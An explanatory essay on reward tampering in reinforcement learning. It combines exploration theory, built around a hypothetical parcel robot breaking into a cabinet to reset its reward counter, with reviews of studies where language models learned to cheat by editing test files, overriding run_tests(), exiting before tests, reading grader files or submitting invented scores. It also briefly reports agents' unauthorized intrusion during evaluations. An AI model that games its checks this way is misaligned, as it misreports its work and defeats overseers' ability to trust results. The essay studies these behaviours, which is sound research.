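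An agent that wants to protect its goals may still tamper with the reward process. In a footnote to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope wrote that the agent would probably want control of the reward button to prevent changes it wouldn't endorse. The parcel robot could then break into the cabinet to disconnect the counter, even if it had no interest in a high score. Byrnes did not offer deliberate avoidance as a safety proposal. He was very unhappy with the possibility that agents would lock in their goals before people had got those goals right.

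### Planning to tamper without having done it before

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that learns a model of how the world works, including where its rewards come from, and plans far ahead to get as much reward as possible. They argue that such an agent may work out that it can interfere with its reward and then test the idea on purpose, so it doesn't need to discover tampering by chance.

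Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience so far fits two explanations equally well: its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera reads. To find out, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper, which rules out the first explanation. From then on, it tries to control what the camera reads.

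The agent has never received any reward for tampering until it tries the paper. It gets the idea from its model of the world. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen reasons that if people can think of possible explanations for where rewards come from, a very advanced agent can too.

A version of the parcel robot that plans ahead can find the test worthwhile even if it doubts that the test will work. Suppose a trip to the cabinet means delivering 40 fewer parcels, and that if the robot's reward does come from the counter, pressing the button adds 10,000 per shift. With 1,000 shifts left, the trip increases its reward on average if the chance that the reward comes from the counter is, by the robot's estimate, above four in a million. If the robot cares only about the current shift, the chance has to be above 0.4%. The number of steps to the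 cabinet affects only how many deliveries the robot misses and how likely it is to fail. The robot has to try only this one plan, whereas the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen studied with Catt and Hutter have to try everything.

In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists the assumptions behind the argument. The agent must be at least as good as people at thinking of explanations, and must act rationally when deciding what to learn. It must not be strongly biased against the explanation that involves the camera, and it must be able to test that explanation without losing much. Cohen also assumes that a sufficiently capable agent can probably find a way to intervene unless theory rules it out, and that it could beat less capable opponents, such as people trying to stop it.

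Cohen acknowledges that some agents wouldn't meet these conditions. An agent that had only seen chessboards might never consider that its reward came from a computer's memory. One that planned only a short way ahead would give up relatively more to run the test, and one that had stopped learning would gain nothing from it.

The disagreement with Turner is about whether a capable agent will plan for reward at all. Cohen's essay answers people who think it won't. Suppose an agent gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must use the rewards from its early tries to work out what produces reward, then do more of that. Cohen argues that an agent that has learned this strategy would try it elsewhere too. His opponents replied that a person facing a new game starts with ideas about what counts as success and adjusts them. Cohen thought this amounted to the same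 thing when reward is the measure of success.

The video-game example shows that an agent may need to investigate its rewards in games, but it could still care about something else when it fixes software. Cohen's argument also assumes an idealized planner, and he thinks an agent might not explore as rationally as the argument requires if training keeps it close to a policy that imitates people. The penalty in language-model training for moving away from the starting model has a similar effect, because much of the text that model learned to imitate was written by people. The protection this gives depends on how strong the penalty is and how often the starting model would tamper anyway.

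## Whether every step must be found by chance

The parcel robot's odds of one in ten billion depend on three assumptions about the five actions between its station and the reset button: that the robot would normally do something else at each step, that it takes each needed action by a separate accident, and that it gets no reward until the last one. If any of these is wrong, the odds can change by many orders of magnitude.

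### Only deviations are costly

Suppose the cabinet stands beside a bin at the far end of the warehouse, and the route to the button has ten steps. The robot already takes seven of them, such as driving down the aisle and turning at the corner, whenever it delivers a parcel to that bin. The other three are deviations, steps at which the needed action differs from the one the robot would normally take: picking up the key, unlocking the cabinet and pressing the button. As before, the robot takes its usual action with probability 0.91 and any other with probability 0.01. It completes the route with probability

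$$0.91^7 \times 0.01^3 \approx 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about 5 in 10 million. If all ten steps were deviations, the probability would be $10^{-20}$.

| Deviations among ten steps | Chance of completing the route |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 230 |
| 2 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| 5 | 1 in 16 billion |
| 10 | 1 in $10^{20}$ |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 5.3 million rollouts. Over that many shifts, the robot with three deviations has a 94% chance of at least one break-in. With five deviations, the chance is about one in 3,000.

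Training on parcels makes this break-in more likely. A robot that chose every action at random would complete the ten steps once in ten billion attempts, about 5,000 times less often than the trained robot. In the earlier five-step example, where every step was a deviation, training had the opposite effect. Raising $\varepsilon$ increases the chance of the break-in only up to a point, because more exploration also makes the robot stray from the seven ordinary steps. The chance is highest when $\varepsilon$ is one third, and is still only about 3 in a million.

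The deviations aren't always obvious, because the robot's usual action depends on where the last deviation left it. A robot holding a key might normally put it down to free its gripper for parcels. Carrying the key down the aisle would then be a deviation at every step, and the route would be far less likely than if only its three unusual-looking actions were deviations.

### Rewards along the way

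If each step of the five-step route earns its own reward, the robot learns each step before it has to find the next. It then needs only about 500 tries in all, like the robot that could restart from its furthest point, or about 610 if it takes each learned step only 91% of the time. Both figures depend on one reward being enough to teach a step.

If only some steps earn a reward, the longest stretch without one takes most of the tries. When the robot is rewarded for taking the key and for pressing the button, it needs about 10,000 tries to get the key and then a little over a million more to press the button.

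For an epsilon-greedy robot, a partial reward also has to be large enough to outweigh the loss from the step that earns it. The robot loses 40 parcels by leaving the station. If leaving earns a reward of 20, the robot still loses 20 overall, so its probability of leaving stays at 0.01. The same reward raises a Boltzmann robot's probability of leaving from 0.016 to about 0.11, at a temperature of 10 and with its other eight alternatives unchanged.

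Training can reinforce some steps towards tampering, usually without the designers intending it, because those steps also help with the ordinary task. A coding agent will probably pass more tests if it opens the test file and sees what its fix has to do, so training strengthens the habit of opening test files. It strengthens running tests and editing files for the same reason. After enough ordinary training, the agent may only have to deviate once to tamper, by editing the expected value in a test instead of the code. If its reward is the share of tests passed, changing one test raises the reward immediately, and the agent can learn to change the others later.

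Other routes probably have no such stages. If the scores are on a separate server, the agent has to find a password, log in and locate the right record, and none of this helps it fix software. The locked cabinet is similar, unless the robot also has to open the cabinet for its work. Designers can also make the rest of a route harder to find by penalizing one step, for example by deducting reward when an agent opens files outside its project.

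### The myopic exploration gap

Dann and colleagues combine these effects into a single quantity, which measures how easily an agent that currently prefers an inferior policy $\pi$ will discover a better policy $\pi'$ through its random actions. They call epsilon-greedy, Boltzmann and similar methods "myopic exploration" because they randomize the agent's actions without any plan for what to learn.

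Let an episode have $H$ steps and a total reward between 0 and 1, and let $V^\pi$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$. For an agent that keeps a separate estimate for every situation and action, the myopic exploration gap is

$$\alpha(\pi) = \max_{\pi',\,c\ge 1}\; \frac{V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi}}{\sqrt{c}}$$

The number $c$ must be large enough that, in every situation and at every step, neither policy takes any action more than $c$ times as often as the exploring agent does. The numerator is the available improvement, and a large $c$ means the agent rarely tries the behaviour that would produce it.

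The better policy doesn't have to be the best one. Suppose a new way of gripping parcels would improve the robot's reward by 0.01 and takes one deviation, so $c$ is about 100 and the gap is $0.01/10 = 0.001$. Pressing the button would improve the reward by 0.9, but it takes five deviations, so $c$ is $10^{10}$ and the gap is only 0.000009. The robot will probably find the better grip long before the button. Once it has found all the nearby improvements, only the gap for the button is left.

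An epsilon-greedy agent produces any particular string of $H$ actions with probability at least $(\varepsilon/A)^H$, so $c$ never has to exceed $(A/\varepsilon)^H$. Putting this into the definition gives the worst-case bound, where $V^*$ is the average reward of the best policy:

$$\alpha(\pi) \ge \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{A}\right)^{H/2}\big(V^* - V^\pi\big)$$

The exponent is $H/2$ because the definition divides by the square root of $c$.

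The number of episodes needed grows as $1/\alpha^2$. An agent generally needs about $1/\Delta^2$ samples to tell apart two averages that differ by $\Delta$, because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. If only one episode in $c$ provides a useful sample, the agent needs about $c/\Delta^2$ episodes, which is $1/\alpha^2$. For the robot and the button, this is about 12 billion, close to the ten billion from multiplying the steps.

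The proof compares two totals. Suppose the agent spends $K$ episodes on policies with gaps of at least $\alpha$ and similar values of $c$. Each falls short of some better policy by at least $\alpha\sqrt{c}$, for a total of at least $K\alpha\sqrt{c}$. But the agent refits its estimates to all its data before every episode, which keeps the total shortfall below roughly $H\sqrt{cKd}$, where $d$ measures how complicated the estimates can be. Combining the two gives

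$$K \lesssim \frac{H^2 d}{\alpha^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Dann and colleagues also construct tasks with $S$ situations in which an epsilon-greedy agent really does need on the order of $S/\alpha^2$ episodes, so no general proof could remove the square.

The gap is large if random exploration already takes every action in every situation reasonably often, or if different actions have similar effects. If changing the action changes the probability of any next situation by a factor of at most $1 + 1/H$, then $c$ is at most about $2.7A/\varepsilon$, however long the episode is. For the robot, this bound is about 270, and it falls to 100 if actions have no effect on what comes next. Locks are the opposite case, since the robot can't open the door unless it has already taken the key.

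Rewards matter as much as the effects of actions. Dann and colleagues describe a grid in which the agent can only just reach a goal within its 13 steps. In one version, only the goal gives a reward. In another, there are breadcrumbs every $B$ steps along the way, each worth $1/(2H)$, and the gap of any inferior policy is at least

$$\frac{1}{2H}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{A}\right)^{B/2}$$

The exponent now depends on the distance between breadcrumbs instead of the length of the whole route. With the robot's value of $\varepsilon/A = 0.01$, the term $1/\alpha^2$ is $4 \times 10^{26}$ when only the goal gives a reward. It falls to at most 680 million with a breadcrumb every three steps and 68,000 with one at every step.

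In a third version, the breadcrumbs lead to the wrong corner. The agent learns to follow them, and once it collects them all, its gap is as small as it would be without breadcrumbs. Sorting parcels affects the robot in the same way, because each parcel gives it a small reward for staying away from the cabinet.

Partial rewards may also fail to help if the agent later loses them. In another example, an agent gets 1 for the first correct step towards a goal and loses 1 if it later strays, so every complete route earns the same total as when only the goal gave a reward. Dann and colleagues show that the gap doesn't change. An agent whose estimates start at $-1$ can need exponentially many episodes. An agent whose estimates start at 0 still learns quickly, but because of its optimism rather than its random actions, since it expects no penalty until it has received one.

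An agent can succeed even when the gap is small. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives an example with $T$ steps. The best route gives a reward of 1 at every step, and a completely different route gives $T-1$ in total. The task is easy because the agent only has to follow the immediate rewards. But the theory can't rule out that the agent settles on the second route at some point, and from there the gap is tiny, so the guarantee is no better than the worst case.

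### Repeating a random action

The exploration method can also make the steps dependent on one another. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, repeating one random action ten times is as unlikely as taking any particular series of ten different ones. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2021), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, simulated an agent whose preferred action was always to move down in an open grid. Even with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it hardly ever left a narrow band around its usual path.

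One remedy is to let a random action last for several steps. With probability $\varepsilon$, the agent draws a random action and a number $n$, then repeats the action for $n$ steps. The probability of each $n$ is proportional to $1/n^2$, so 61% of these actions last a single step and about 6% last ten steps or more.

Suppose the robot has to drive ten steps down a side aisle that it never normally enters. An epsilon-greedy robot does this with probability $10^{-20}$. With repeats, the robot needs only one random choice, and the probability is

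$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.064 = 0.00064$$

or about one in 1,600. Doubling the length of the aisle only halves the chance.

Repeating actions can get the robot to a distant cabinet, but the five actions at the cabinet are all different, so the robot still needs five separate random choices. If repeating an action would spoil the sequence, the first four choices must also each last exactly one step. The probability is then $(0.01 \times 0.61)^4 \times 0.01$, or one in 73 billion, about a seventh of the probability under ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration.

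The experiments fit this calculation. The new method learned faster on four small tasks with scarce rewards, including a version of Deep Sea in which the same action always moves the agent right. When Dabney and colleagues scrambled the actions so that the action for moving right could differ from square to square, the method did no better than epsilon-greedy. Adding walls or traps to a grid also reduced its advantage.

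They also tested the method on 57 Atari games with an agent called R2D2, using a scale on which random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The method raised the median score from 14.3 to 16.6 and reduced the average shortfall from the human score, counting any game at or above human level as zero, from 0.102 to 0.077. With a novelty bonus instead, the agent's median was 9.4 and its shortfall was 0.151. Novelty bonuses often did better on the games hardest to explore, but they greatly lowered the agent's scores on the others.

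A later method can string different actions together. Futuhi, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *ETGL-DDPG*, call repeated actions "directionless" because the agent doesn't use its experience to choose them. Their agent searches its stored experience for a series of actions that leads to a rarely visited situation, then carries out that series. If the parcel robot explored like this, one accidental trip to the cabinet with the key might be enough for it to return on purpose, without any reward for doing so.

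### How far ahead an agent has to look

Random exploration often works on long tasks, even though the worst-case formulas imply that it should fail on most of them. To find out why, Laidlaw and colleagues studied 155 benchmark tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from a set of generated games called Procgen, and 33 gridworlds. The tasks last 10 to 200 steps and involve no chance events. For each task, they listed every situation an agent could reach, up to tens of millions of them, to calculate the exact value of every action.

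In about two-thirds of the tasks, an agent could act optimally by choosing the action that would lead to the most reward if it acted completely at random afterwards. This was true of 80 of the 95 tasks that PPO solved within five million steps, but only 24 of the 60 that it didn't. In most of the remaining tasks that PPO solved, looking a few steps further ahead was enough.

The "effective horizon" measures how much work this takes. A simple planner tries every string of $k$ actions, follows each with $m$ random completions of the episode, and keeps the first action of the string with the best average. It then does the same for the next step. With $A$ actions, it needs $A^k m$ attempts for each step, and the effective horizon is the corresponding exponent:

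$$H_{\text{eff}} = k + \log_A m$$

for the cheapest $k$ and $m$ that find the best policy at least half the time. If every correct action earns a reward, the effective horizon hardly grows with the length of the task. If only one string of actions earns anything, it is about as long as the task itself.

Looking only one step ahead can therefore still require a very large number of attempts. Suppose the parcel robot has no parcels to sort, so only pressing the button gives reward. If it leaves the station and then acts at random, it presses the button one time in 10,000. If it starts with any other action, it never does. To discover that leaving is the best first action under random play, the robot needs about 10,000 random completions for each of its ten possible first actions. That is about 100,000 attempts, which gives an effective horizon of five.

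Reward from parcels can hide even this small signal. Suppose pressing the button is worth 10,000, so leaving and then acting at random is worth 1 on average. If random actions at the station earn 2 parcels, staying looks better. The robot then has to look two steps ahead, to leaving and taking the key, which is worth 10 on average. It now has 100 two-step strings to try, with about 1,000 completions each, so it still needs about 100,000 attempts.

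Two of the benchmark tasks show that the number of steps an agent must look ahead does not alone determine how many attempts it needs. In the first 15 decisions of *Montezuma's Revenge*, looking one step ahead is enough, but the effective horizon could be as high as 8.2. With 18 possible actions, that means up to 20 billion attempts per decision. In a small gridworld with a key and a locked door, an agent would have to look 11 steps ahead to see the reward. With six possible actions, finding one exact sequence of 11 would take about 360 million attempts. But the agent has 100 steps to reach the key, the door and the goal by chance, and many different paths work, so the effective horizon is at most 3.6, which means at most about 630 attempts per decision.

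The measure predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would solve a task, compared with 63% for the worst-case formula. When the researchers added partial rewards in the gridworlds for getting closer to the goal, picking up objects or opening doors, changes in the effective horizon helped predict how much faster or slower PPO and DQN learned. The researchers could also replace the random completions with those of a pretrained policy, which makes the measure more relevant to agents that don't start from scratch.

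The effective horizon can overestimate the training needed when an agent reuses a skill. In a 30-step version of *Pong*, it implies about five billion steps of training, but PPO and DQN needed fewer than 500,000. The researchers suggest that the agents learned once how to hit the ball and then did so in every round, whereas the calculation assumes that each step must be learned separately.

The results also hold when tasks aren't perfectly predictable. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis with a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action. An agent could still come close to the best score in more than half the tasks by looking one step ahead, and in many others by looking two to five steps ahead. They also built a learning algorithm that explores only at random and looks a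 few steps ahead. It did as well as PPO and DQN in 85% of the tasks that both solved, and it solved none of the tasks that both failed.

These figures don't show how often an agent would find a way to tamper. People design benchmark tasks to be learnable, and usually place the rewards where an agent has some chance of finding them. Designers who lock a reset button in a cabinet are trying to keep the robot from reaching it. To calculate the effective horizon for the button, they would need a complete list of the situations the robot could reach, including the ones in which it is already tampering.

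## How often models have found tampering in experiments

Some researchers have given agents a way to cheat and counted how often the agents used it. Nearly all of these experiments use exploits that require only one decision to cheat, such as rewriting the test that grades the agent. Small agents find such exploits almost immediately. Results for language models vary much more and depend heavily on how likely the model was to cheat before training.

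### A reset action within reach

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, trained small agents from scratch in a gridworld where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The agent had four "needs", which fell when it saw a new view, picked something up, dropped something, or opened or closed a door. At each step, it also earned a bonus equal to the fall in a weighted sum of the squared needs.

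Metoyer then changed one of the agent's seven actions, which normally does nothing, into a reset that sets all four needs to zero. Using it at the start of an episode earns a bonus of 0.64, the maximum for a whole episode. This is tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, because it changes the reward function's input.

All 20 training runs solved the task without the reset, but only four did with it. The success rate averaged over training fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it. Agents trained without any bonus averaged 0.286 in separate runs, so a bonus the agent could give itself seems to have been worse than no bonus.

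An agent that acts at random finds the reset easily, pressing it about 91 times in a 640-step episode. If the reset had required a particular sequence of five actions, such an agent would still have entered it about 120 times in the two million steps of training. If it had required ten, the agent would have entered the sequence in only about one training run out of 140.

In the last tenth of training, however, the agents pressed the reset on 7.9% of steps, less often than the 14.3% expected from random actions, so they hadn't learned to press it constantly. Metoyer had seen something similar in an earlier study, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), where 2 of 80 runs solved the same task when the agents had a reset, compared with 71 of 80 when they didn't. The agents with a reset still acted almost at random at the end of training. Metoyer therefore makes the weaker claim that the agents failed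 to learn the task, not that they learned to tamper.

Giving up on the task to tamper didn't even maximize reward. In the earlier study, the agents with a reset collected about 0.7 per episode. In the best routes Metoyer found, the agent presses the reset once or twice, still reaches the goal, and collects at least 1.46. The agents probably gave up on the task because the reset removed the partial rewards that would have led them to the goal. Once the needs are close to zero, picking up the key or opening the door adds very little reward. A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for all 20 runs to solve the task again, while a penalty of 0.01 helped only three.

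### Cheating in a single answer

Some language models cheat without any reinforcement learning on the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned classic safety gridworlds into text and found that models scored well on the visible reward but badly on a hidden measure of safety. Reinforcement learning widened the gap because the models settled on strategies that earned reward quickly before they discovered safer ones. In these tasks, the models easily sampled the exploit but failed to find the behaviour the designers wanted through exploration.

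*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) looked at tampering more directly, by giving language models an arithmetic puzzle in which they combine some numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model can see and rewrite both the file for its answer and the file containing the test, and it earns the reward if the test passes. It can therefore solve the puzzle, make the test accept anything, or change the target to a number it can reach. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately, so they could tell which rewards the model had earned honestly.

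Two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the puzzle. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended up cheating on about 60% of problems, always by changing the target.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 answers from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. O4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and the researchers kept every answer that passed the test, so about 1.2% of the examples (some 190) were exploits. After this fine-tuning, several models that hadn't learned to cheat before did so. Their exploit rates were close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning but were rising within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 96% in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B still didn't learn to cheat, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

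When the researchers removed the roughly 190 exploits from the examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again, it hardly ever cheated. With those examples included, it had learned to cheat quickly. In another test, the researchers kept the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. All three small models tested began cheating sooner with 10% or 20% than with 5%. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, had cheated in fewer than 20% of cases after the original fine-tuning, but reached about 80% with each of these mixtures.

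Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, measured how often a model cheated before training, so their result can be compared with the formulas. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the answer, but didn't say that the model could replace this function by defining its own. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. In every run with the loophole and no countermeasure, cheating became widespread after about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models cheated on 79% of test problems. Models trained without the loophole cheated about 0% of the time.

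At 256 answers per step, a model that attempts the exploit 0.09% of the time does so about once every four steps. Even if training had not increased that rate, the model would have made about 20 attempts by the time cheating became dominant, so a run of this length was almost certain to sample the exploit.

If the exploit had required two independent decisions, each with a probability of 0.09%, the model would have produced it about once in every 1.2 million answers. A full run of 200 steps samples only 51,200 answers, so the model would have had about a 4% chance of producing the exploit at least once.

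The researchers also tried two prompts that gave the model more information. In one, they explained that the tests raise an error when an answer fails, and in the other, they stated outright that a model-written `run_tests()` would overwrite the original. The model learned to cheat within 200 steps in both cases, although they ran each version only once. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* uses a similar coding task and adds a medical conversation task that partly rewards telling users what they want to hear. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit that reward too, which is reward hacking without tampering.

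### What the model knows before training

A model may know about an exploit and still rarely use it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a study done at the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated an Anthropic experiment with models that anyone can download. The researchers trained the models on difficult programming problems with three loopholes. A model could return an object that counts as equal to everything, end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or alter the testing framework to report a pass.

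In one version, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most training settings. In another version, the prompt didn't mention the exploits, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 artificial documents that described them, such as invented news articles and blog posts. The two Olmo models learned to cheat in both of their training runs, while the two GPT-OSS models didn't in either of theirs. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the descriptions in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat.

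When asked general questions about reward hacking, models trained on documents about the exploits mentioned those specific exploits 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But without hints, the document-trained models used the exploits very rarely before reinforcement learning, and the original models never did. To get the document-trained models to learn, Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration by sampling more attempts per problem and raising the upper clipping limit.

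*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, reports less success at finding exploits. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. The easiest requires only a particular string in a comment. One of the harder ones involves changing the test inputs to cases whose answers the program already contains. The researchers put clues to the exploit in each problem's text, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages. They trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many ways, including giving them feedback and a second attempt. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent exploits were just buggy programs that passed weak tests.

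This looks at odds with the LeetCode result, where a smaller model from the same family learned to cheat every time. One difference is that the LeetCode model could use the same exploit on every problem. Here, 750 problems are spread over 26 exploit types, or about 29 problems per type, so an exploit that works on one problem often fails on the next. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalize from one exploit to others. In a follow-up experiment, it fine-tuned models on 13 types and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits when the prompt asked for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS cheated about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%.

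GPT-OSS can also learn to cheat in reinforcement learning, although it didn't after reading the artificial documents. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied programming environments with loopholes. Both models reliably learned to cheat, and also cheated in new environments that were built differently. So whether a model finds exploits can depend on its training environments as well as the model itself.

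| Task | What the model had to go on | Models that learned to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzle | The test file itself | 2 of 8 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | The test file and about 190 examples of cheating | Several of the other 6 |
| LeetCode problems | The name of the test function | 1 of 1, in every run |
| 26 exploit types | Clues in the problem texts | Slowly, if at all |
| Contest problems | Descriptions of the exploits in the prompt | 4 of 4 |
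| Contest problems | Documents about the exploits, read beforehand | 2 of 4 |

A model can carry out each of these exploits within a single answer, so the differences between the rows have little to do with length. The differences come mostly from how often the model starts to cheat and whether the same exploit works often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Exploits with more than one step

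The five projects by Metoyer, Khalifa, Wong, Golechha and EleutherAI cover about 30 kinds of exploit, each of which takes one decision. Two benchmarks include longer exploits, but few of those take many decisions. Both benchmarks test finished models without training them further, so their rates measure how often a trained model cheats. That may be very different from how often a model would first discover the exploit during training.

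*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks such as searching logs, building a data pipeline or speeding up a program. The prompt didn't mention exploits or monitoring. The chances to cheat came from files the models could find while working, such as a checking script or the grader's records. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, while o3 cheated in 11.8% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. Only some of this cheating was tampering, since more than half of the exploits involved using leaked information or faking intermediate work.

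Thaman ran few enough tests that the true rate for the two Claude models could still be as high as 1.3%, or 13,000 exploits in a million rollouts.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven, in which later tasks need the results of earlier ones. Models rarely cheated in chains of one or two tasks. The rate rose moderately up to four tasks, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five, and then levelled off.

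These figures measure the length of the honest work, so they don't show that models are good at finding long exploits. In one log-searching task, the honest solution takes about eight tool calls. One run of o3 cheated in two, by listing a directory and then copying the answers from a file that belonged to the grader. A longer chain also gives the model more chances to cheat, but if each task carried the same risk, the rate would rise gradually instead of jumping at five. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task in each family, which is the first whose result the model can't check for itself.

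Harder tasks had a similar effect. Thaman made the honest work longer while leaving the exploits unchanged, and the median number of tool calls in successful honest solutions rose from 12 to 23. The exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. A short exploit may be more attractive when the honest solution is long, but these results don't show how often a model would find a long exploit.

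Some of the exploits took several actions. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, worked out that the script never opened the trained model, and then submitted invented scores and an empty model file. It had little reason to submit an empty file except as part of this plan. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. This supports the view that a pretrained model can carry out several steps as one plan, although a written justification doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

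*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a longer exploit is harder to find. Language models played text games, and the prompt told them they could also browse a set of files. The researchers planted exploits in the files, including hidden solutions and source code with bugs. In Wordle, for example, where the player has a few guesses to find a secret word, the game filled in a guess that was too short with letters from that word. Most of these exploits involve reading information or using a bug, so they are reward hacking without tampering.

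Averaged across 12 models, models exploited the bugs at least once in 34.8% of three-game runs and the hidden solutions at least once in 12.7%. In two-player games, models read their opponent's private instructions in 17.5% of runs and altered what the opponent saw in 3.8%.

Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of the exploit by hiding the Wordle solution in six ways. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the next levels, the file was among others in the model's starting folder, then one or two folders deeper. At the hardest level, it was encrypted and placed in a crowded set of folders, with the key in a separate folder, so the model had to find both files and decrypt the solution. Browsing the folders didn't use up turns in the game.

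The exploit rate fell at each level. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the solution every time when the prompt gave its location and never at any other level. The exploit therefore seems less likely when it takes more steps, even for models that can plan. But the rate only measures whether a model read the file, so it doesn't distinguish models that never looked for it from those that looked and gave up.

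In another Wordle experiment, three models played runs of ten games and remembered the earlier ones. They often played several games before they first read the hidden solution, but after that they nearly always read it again. The models' parameters didn't change between games, so they repeated the exploit because of what they remembered. A training run that started each game with an empty memory could miss exploits that a model finds only after several games, unless it sampled enough separate attempts to compensate.

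During evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorized intrusion that lasted for days. This shows that trained models can complete long sequences of actions, but not that random exploration would find such sequences.

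## Whether a rare success is enough to change the policy

The earlier calculations stopped at the first break-in, but a robot that has pressed the reset button once hasn't yet learned to press it. Training has to make the break-in more likely, and the robot then has to break in again before training on its other rewards undoes the change. The number of successes needed depends on the learning algorithm, its settings and what else the robot can do to earn reward.

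### What a value-based agent keeps

When a Q-learning robot presses the button, it updates only its estimate for that action. Suppose it valued every action at the open cabinet at about 100, the button adds 10,000 to its reward, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is close to 1. The estimate then rises to about 1,100, and the robot now presses the button with probability 0.91 instead of 0.01 whenever it stands at the open cabinet. But its estimates for the four earlier steps haven't changed, so it must take all four by random exploration again to get back there. The chance of a second break-in is about $0.01^4 \times 0.91$, or one in 110 million per attempt, compared with one in ten billion for the first.

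A replay buffer, which stores past steps so that the learning algorithm can reuse them in later updates, can shorten that wait. DQN and many other value-based agents have one. The algorithm can replay the five steps of the first break-in until the reward has spread back to the station. After that single success, the robot would then complete the sequence in $0.91^5$, or 62%, of its attempts.

The agent can also fail to learn from a rare success. In its standard Atari setup, DQN stores the last million steps and replays 32 of them for every four new ones, so it uses each step about eight times before discarding it. If those updates are too small or come in the wrong order, DQN may discard the successful steps before the reward affects its value estimates at the station.

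### The average push and the actual one

Policy-gradient methods usually use a batch of attempts for one or a few updates and then discard it, so they can't return to an old success. Suppose a break-in gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. The robot's average reward is then the sequence probability $P$, and the average update points in the direction

$$\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$$

The term $\nabla\log P$ is the push on the policy from one sampled break-in. That push is of ordinary size, but the average push is only $P$ times as large, and for the robot $P$ is one ten-billionth.

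*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that this average can be tiny even when the policy is very bad. Its example is a chain with four actions per situation and a reward only at the end. If the needed action always has a probability below 1/4 and the chain has 600 links, the gradient is smaller than $10^{-71}$, although the best policy is worth at least 75 more than the current one. A gradient close to zero can therefore mean that a policy is nearly optimal or that it almost never reaches the reward. The proof is about the exact gradient, so computing it more accurately would not help.

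However, nearly every batch gives the robot no push towards the button, and a very rare batch gives it a strong one, so the robot never receives this average push.

How strong depends on how the algorithm weights each attempt. The earlier policy-gradient formula used the attempt's reward minus the group's average. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method for language models, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

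$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

This is the group-normalized advantage. If a share $q$ of eight attempts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

according to Lyu and colleagues. A lone success gets about 2.5 and each of the seven failures gets about $-0.35$. If four of the eight succeed, each success gets only 0.94.

Group normalization makes the size of the extra reward irrelevant. If seven shifts earn 100 each and the shift with the break-in earns 10,100, the break-in gets an advantage of 2.5. It would get the same advantage if the button added only one parcel.

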